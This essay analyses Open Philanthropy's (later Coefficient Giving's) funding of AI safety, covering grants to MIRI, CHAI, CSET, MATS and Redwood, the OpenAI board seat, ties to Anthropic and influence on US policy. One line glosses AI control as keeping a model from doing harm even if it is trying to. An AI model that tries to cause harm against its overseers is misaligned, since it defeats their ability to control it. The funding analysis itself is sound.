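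In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI earlier than planned, at $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its staff were still skeptical of MIRI's research as a whole. One good review is weak evidence for raising annual support to two and a half times its previous level. The increase makes more sense under hits-based giving, because the review persuaded staff that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

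| Award | Amount | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgment after the review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | About half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee's combined judgments |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee's combined judgments |

The four grants to MIRI total $14.6 million. A committee on support for effective altruism set the amounts of the last two. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, so the funding grew without a new published argument for the research. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

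MIRI later scaled back its alignment research. MIRI (2024) described a new strategy of expanding its public communication and technical governance teams. This change supports the reviewers' doubts about the research agenda, but Open Philanthropy had also funded MIRI partly for its ability to interest other people in the problem, which is harder to measure.

Stuart Russell faced much less scrutiny of his research plans. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years so he could start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its proposed topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people value by observing what they do. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) mostly discusses Russell's standing and the value of a university center. Staff knew of no comparably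 senior mainstream academic who was more focused on these risks. They hoped a center at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the field, and their reading of the history of philanthropy suggested that successful field-builders very often fund academic centers.

There was fairly good evidence that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) depended on the grant. Russell had already committed most of his other funding and did not plan to announce a center without substantial new money. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and a decision was months away. Open Philanthropy staff recorded a 50% chance that, within two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy renewed the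 grant in 2021 and lists that award at $11,955,246 over five years.

### Policy research at Georgetown and Oxford

In January 2019 the program gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. The grant was ten times the size of CHAI's founding grant. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Staff argued in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) that national security officials often treated technological superiority as the same thing as safety. A country that is ahead in AI can still have an accident or start an arms race. Staff thought governments would probably face more demands to act on AI, and wanted officials to have good advice beforehand.

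The same staff worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too soon and lead to premature regulation. They also wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET. It had given another $8 million that January, and in August it added $38.92 million over three years. The three grants total $101.9 million.

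*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives a slightly higher figure for the last grant. Dewey Murdick, the new director, told the paper that the first grant had been a gamble and the new one was "a huge tangible validation". CSET had published over 120 reports by then, which shows that it was productive but not whether officials acted on the reports.

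Open Philanthropy had less success at Oxford. In 2018 it promised the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) up to £13,428,434 over three years, with part of the money conditional on successful hiring. According to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, this was the largest donation in the history of its Faculty of Philosophy. The grant also covered biosecurity and research on humanity's long-term prospects, so it should not all count as AI funding.

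In late 2020 Oxford barred FHI from hiring or raising money, so funders could not help it add researchers. Tom Ough, who interviewed former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and that the university reacted badly. FHI closed in April 2024. Its staff blamed a hostile bureaucracy, but a former colleague said the institute had often been uncooperative, and another had criticized Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

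The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a program within FHI and later became an independent organization. Open Philanthropy lists $13.0 million in grants to it from 2020 to February 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million for research and for training people who want to enter the field. These figures exclude an additional grant in May 2025.

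### Training people

CHAI and GovAI do research and also train people. Other grants were mainly for training, such as the AI Fellowship, which began in 2018 and supported doctoral students in AI and machine learning.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) gives people mentors and a short period to try safety research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student side project at Stanford that became MATS. It started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Berger, MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

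Open Philanthropy's grants grew with the program. It gave $195,000 in November 2021 and, for the third cohort, $2,047,268 through one nonprofit and $1,538,000 through another.

The 80% figure is good evidence that alumni find jobs in the field and stay there, but a funder can't infer from it how many are there because of MATS. A program that accepts one applicant in twenty selects people who are already capable and motivated, and many of them might have found safety jobs anyway. Suppose that 80 out of 100 scholars enter the field. If 60 of them would have done so without the program, MATS added 20 researchers. If only 20 would have, it added 60, at a third of the cost per additional researcher.

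A MATS alumnus adds little by taking a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. But the program may still help people who would have entered the field anyway to do better work or start two years sooner. Comparing scholars with applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected would give a better estimate of the program's effect. If most of those applicants also ended up in safety jobs, the program's contribution would look much smaller.

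### Open calls

Open Philanthropy originally avoided asking for applications. Toner explained that applicants waste time adapting documents for different funders, so her colleagues preferred to talk with them and write up the case for a grant themselves. But this method favors people whom investigators already know or hear about. A request for proposals, which is a published call for applications that describes the work a funder wants, can reach others.

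In 2021 Open Philanthropy called for proposals for outreach projects and for research on aligning deep learning systems. In 2023 it called for proposals for tests of AI agents. It later partly replaced the outreach call with one for "capacity-building", which covers courses, conferences, local groups, podcasts and similar projects. This call has no deadline, and staff expect to decide most applications within eight weeks. Applicants who mainly want to do policy work or technical research have to apply elsewhere.

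The 2025 call for technical safety research had the clearest effect on spending. After a slow start in 2024, the technical team concluded that more capable AI models had made it easier to study safety by experiment. Researchers now had promising directions, so the main limits were money and people. The team published a detailed list of the research it wanted and changed its approval process to make grants faster. According to Berger, the team gave $46 million in 2024 and, with the call's help, $157 million in 2025, through more than 200 grants. The average grant was therefore under $800,000, far smaller than those that founded CHAI and CSET.

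The call's effect on that increase can't be separated from the effects of faster approvals and growing interest in the field, which came at the same time. The team might also have found some of the same researchers without the call.

### From millions to hundreds of millions

The technical team's total is only part of what the organization spends on AI. Two of the organization's published figures are easy to confuse because both are "over $1 billion". One covers all causes combined in 2025, and the other covers part of the AI work in 2026.

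| What the total includes | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team only | $46 million | $157 million | not published |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| All causes, including global health and farm animals | not shown | over $1 billion | not shown |

Coefficient Giving does not say whether the middle row includes grants for AI policy. The totals are commitments, so a grant paid over three years may count in full in the year staff approve it. Different funders' lists can also give different amounts for the same grant. For example, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) records $6,243,750 for MIRI's 2020 grant because it leaves out $1.46 million from other donors.

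In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because creating new organizations takes so much staff time at first.

A few large grants account for much of the increase. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. It is the biggest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made, nearly three times the one that founded CSET. Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to), is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Its annual support has grown roughly fivefold from about $7 million under its 2022 grant. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double its support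 over the previous four years. It plans to roughly triple its capacity and to study the economics of AI as well as AI progress.

Staff had encouraged both Redwood and Epoch AI to propose bigger plans. Coefficient Giving says that good organizations should have money for computing and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies. It also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organizations to be ready to use their donations well. Both arguments are reasonable, but a funder learns less from the size of a request when its own staff have suggested asking for more.

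Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) applies the same approach to organizations that don't exist yet. It calls for people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, to found ambitious AI safety projects. Berger has acknowledged the danger in a funder taking on this role, and wants Coefficient Giving to avoid believing that it has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

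## Influence on AI companies, Washington and the field

Most of the program's money goes to people who study AI outside the companies that build it, but its largest grant before 2019 went to OpenAI, which was trying to build advanced AI.

### OpenAI and the board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, at $10 million a year for three years. That was more than five times its founding grant to CHAI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

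Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership rather than on what the money would buy. Its staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly in that position. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. He and his colleagues had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely because developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. They thought OpenAI had since moved toward their view.

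Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties on the grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Their dual role mattered to the decision itself, because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisors, including these two, in judging OpenAI to be one of the two organizations that mattered most.

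Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Moskovitz has said that Karnofsky pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance concerns, but that it is hard to show what any one director changes. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky defended the grant mainly because it had given Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. Both men helped make the grant, so their accounts are weak evidence that it worked.

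Critics charge that the grant helped start the race it was meant to make safer. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI already had other donors, who had pledged up to $1 billion, and that without the grant it would probably have turned to investors sooner. One counterargument is that research breakthroughs depend partly on luck, and more money pays for more attempts. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of success, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). The extra chance is smaller for a laboratory that can already afford hundreds of attempts. But OpenAI has since said that it raised only about $135 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth, which is a significant share even if OpenAI could have replaced it.

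Open Philanthropy's approval of OpenAI may have mattered more than its money. It signaled to effective altruists that OpenAI was a respectable place to work, and some took jobs there. Those who joined safety teams may have made the company more careful, but others sped up its progress by improving its models.

Helen Toner managed Open Philanthropy's early grantmaking, became CSET's first director of strategy in 2019, and also joined OpenAI's board in 2021. On November 17, 2023, she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

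Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

Altman's dismissal counts against the reasoning behind the 2017 grant, but it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy controlled OpenAI, because Toner did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Microsoft could hire them all. A board seat secured with a grant when OpenAI depended on donations gave much less influence once it depended on investors.

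### Anthropic and the people who check it

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with five colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote.

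Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The Times put the stake's current value at "billions" of dollars. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth about $1.1 trillion the next day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. At that valuation, a $1 billion stake would be about 0.09% of the company.

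Tax filings do not yet show where the shares went. The latest in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who controls the stake or what its sale will pay for. Giving the shares away removed the couple's personal motive to want Anthropic's price to rise, but if the nonprofit funds AI safety, its grantees still have that motive.

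Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing" and that the company and its competitors should slow down.

Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies because they do important safety work. In October 2026, it made it standard practice to immediately donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The aim is to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". The rule addresses financial conflicts well, because a funder that gives its shares away has little reason to soften its views on regulation, but it does not address personal conflicts.

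The program has extensive ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. Carlsmith (2025), who had led the Worldview Investigations team, announced in November in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Such moves may bring the program's concerns to the company. They also mean that anyone at Coefficient Giving who criticizes Anthropic may be criticizing a former colleague.

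Groups from the same circles now inspect the AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he named METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had, and that it had too many personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

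METR is stricter about money. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies and has not taken funding from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. The donors it names include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute and pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. Pooled funds are a possible gap in this policy, since an AI company's employee could give to one without choosing METR. METR's connection to the program is mainly through people. Cotra works at METR, and in 2024 METR's *Holden Karnofsky* listed Karnofsky as an unpaid advisor and disclosed his marriage.

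Redwood Research depends on Coefficient Giving much more directly. Smith reports that it received $36 million in November 2025, and Berger said that Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". OpenAI brought Redwood in to analyze the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and here OpenAI itself could complain that an investigator owes its budget to donors who backed a rival.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that has published conditions for such inspections. He found that the same names recur on its members' boards and that many of the members grew with effective altruist funding. Page Hedley, for example, runs Guidelight AI Standards and previously worked at OpenAI, CSET and Longview. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the young researchers Karnofsky consulted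 in 2016, co-founded another member, Transluce.

The overlap has not produced agreement. Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight with Hedley, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People in this network will criticize Anthropic harshly for recklessness, but they may be slower to notice mistakes they share with it, such as overestimating how dangerous a model is. Evaluators with no stake in the debate over catastrophic risk would be better placed to catch those mistakes, but few organizations outside the network have the skills or the access. Berger answers that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, so donors have to build the expertise first, and regulators can hire the experts later.

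### Washington

The program took the same approach in government, training people before officials knew they needed them. In 2021 it launched the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, which placed people with technical knowledge in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit started in 2022 by Remco Zwetsloot, formerly of CSET, took over the fellowship with Open Philanthropy's support.

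Luke Muehlhauser, who led the program's policy grantmaking, published twelve tentative ideas for US policy in April 2023. He proposed that the government track advanced chips, license the largest computing clusters and the development of the most capable models, require security and outside testing, and be able to shut down a dangerous training run quickly. He also suggested rules for reporting accidents and clearer liability for developers. He presented the list as his own and not as Open Philanthropy's position.

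That October, Politico's Brendan Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, some of them in congressional offices working on AI legislation. Critics told him that the network was steering lawmakers toward distant catastrophes and toward licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, both tied to Open Philanthropy, from smaller competitors. In December he reported that the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive was Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director.

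Horizon replied that it does not tell fellows what to work on or which policies to support, and RAND said that its funders do not determine its conclusions. Outside funding for congressional staff is also not new, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run science fellowships in Congress since 1973. But a funder can still have an effect without instructing fellows, by picking an organization that tends to select people who already take catastrophic risk seriously. An office with no other AI specialist may rely on the fellow it gets.

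The executive order is the best test of this influence. It required companies to tell the government about very large training runs (more than 10²⁶ operations) and to report the results of safety tests. These rules resemble several of Muehlhauser's ideas, but the order did not require the licenses he wanted. The program had helped put advisors near the decision, but OpenAI and others had also publicly called for some oversight, so the resemblance does not prove that the grants caused the rules. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

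Researchers who study present harms from AI object to the overall direction of this spending. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that effective altruists were funding "a dangerous brand of 'AI safety'". She wrote that their money helped build the powerful general systems they claimed to fear and drew students toward speculative problems. In 2023, she and her co-authors on the language-model paper argued that talk of future superintelligence distracts from harms that companies are already causing, including exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few firms. On this view, fear of AI also makes the companies' products seem more powerful than they are.

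Open Philanthropy usually answers that its focus is neglected, while other funders already work on bias and jobs. That justifies a donor's choice of cause but does not fully answer Gebru, whose complaint is partly about attention. A congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and an extra one on rogue AI may replace one on labor. However, the two sides want some of the same rules. A requirement to test models and report accidents would help with both kinds of harm.

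Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, think the program's success is harmful. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in 2023 that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and that many safety experts are "paid to be doomers". He compared them to sincere campaigners for Prohibition whose cause enriched bootleggers. The bootleggers in his analogy are large AI companies that want regulation to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

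The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt supports this view in her newsletter *AI Panic* with maps of the organizations that effective altruist donors fund. The common funding she describes is real and relevant. But the network's total funding is a poor measure of a campaign, because it combines doctoral fellowships and laboratory research with lobbying. Many of the program's grants go to technical researchers who never speak to a legislator. Funding also doesn't determine who is right. Companies that oppose regulation pay their advocates too, and the program held its view of the danger before there was a field to fund.

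### A field with one main funder

Other donors have always funded the field alongside the program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first investment round. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Neither has matched the program in size. Only one other donor briefly looked able to, before it collapsed.

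Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 under Nick Beckstead, who had helped start Open Philanthropy's AI work. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and related causes. FTX went bankrupt in November after using its customers' money, and the fund's whole staff resigned. Some grantees worried they would have to return money they had already spent. The bankruptcy left more applicants dependent on Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from groups that had lost funding but also paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much more selective it had to be.

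In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several areas even though it was financially healthy. These included the possible moral status of AI systems, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and the rationalist community, a movement that promotes clearer reasoning and overlaps with AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, lost a major funder and appealed to the public for donations. Moskovitz said that such grants used his attention and hurt his reputation as well as costing him money, and that he wanted other donors to take over funding work he did not wish to defend. Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend that work to other donors.

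Moskovitz was entitled to make that choice, but it exposed a weakness in the field. Researchers at Lightcone and elsewhere had planned around the judgment of Open Philanthropy's staff, but the final decision belonged to two people with reputations to protect. Critics add that applicants learn what a dominant funder likes and stop proposing anything else. More donors help only if they think differently. If a competent funder wrongly rejects 30% of good ideas, three funders who judge independently would all reject only 2.7% of them (0.3³). If all three consult the same advisors, the figure could stay close to 30%.

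Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, objects more broadly that large-scale philanthropy gives private donors power over public life that tax breaks subsidize and voters cannot take away. He and Berger debated the new AI fortunes in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither majority support nor a market. This is a good defense of paying for unpopular research, but a less convincing one for influencing laws, where a lack of majority support is a reason for caution.

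AI companies are now creating fortunes far larger than Moskovitz's. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If they gave away 10% of that each year and a tenth of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year. That is a little over half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving is on track to give to all its causes in 2026, according to Smith. But Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) reports that the effective altruism movement is still dealing with the damage from FTX, another fortune that depended on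 the value of one young company.

The value of the founders' pledges already changes with Anthropic's share price. The stock closed at around $97 on its first day and fell to $85 the next, which cut the pledges by about $16 billion. TNW describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The danger is greatest if a serious accident causes the share price to crash, because safety groups would lose money when they had the most to investigate.

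The new wealth could still reduce the field's dependence on one couple. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, to a fund that Anthropic will wholly own. The fund cannot use those shares for lobbying or political gifts. OpenAI's foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease. Thousands of Anthropic employees can also decide for themselves where to give, and the company matches their gifts of shares.

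But many of them may choose Coefficient Giving, which Smith calls a favorite of Anthropic's executives. The money would then come from more people, but the same staff would decide where it went. Berger denies that his organization is "the Anthropic Foundation" and says it has no personal stake in the rivalry between the companies. He also told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much the new donors would bring, since each will decide individually.
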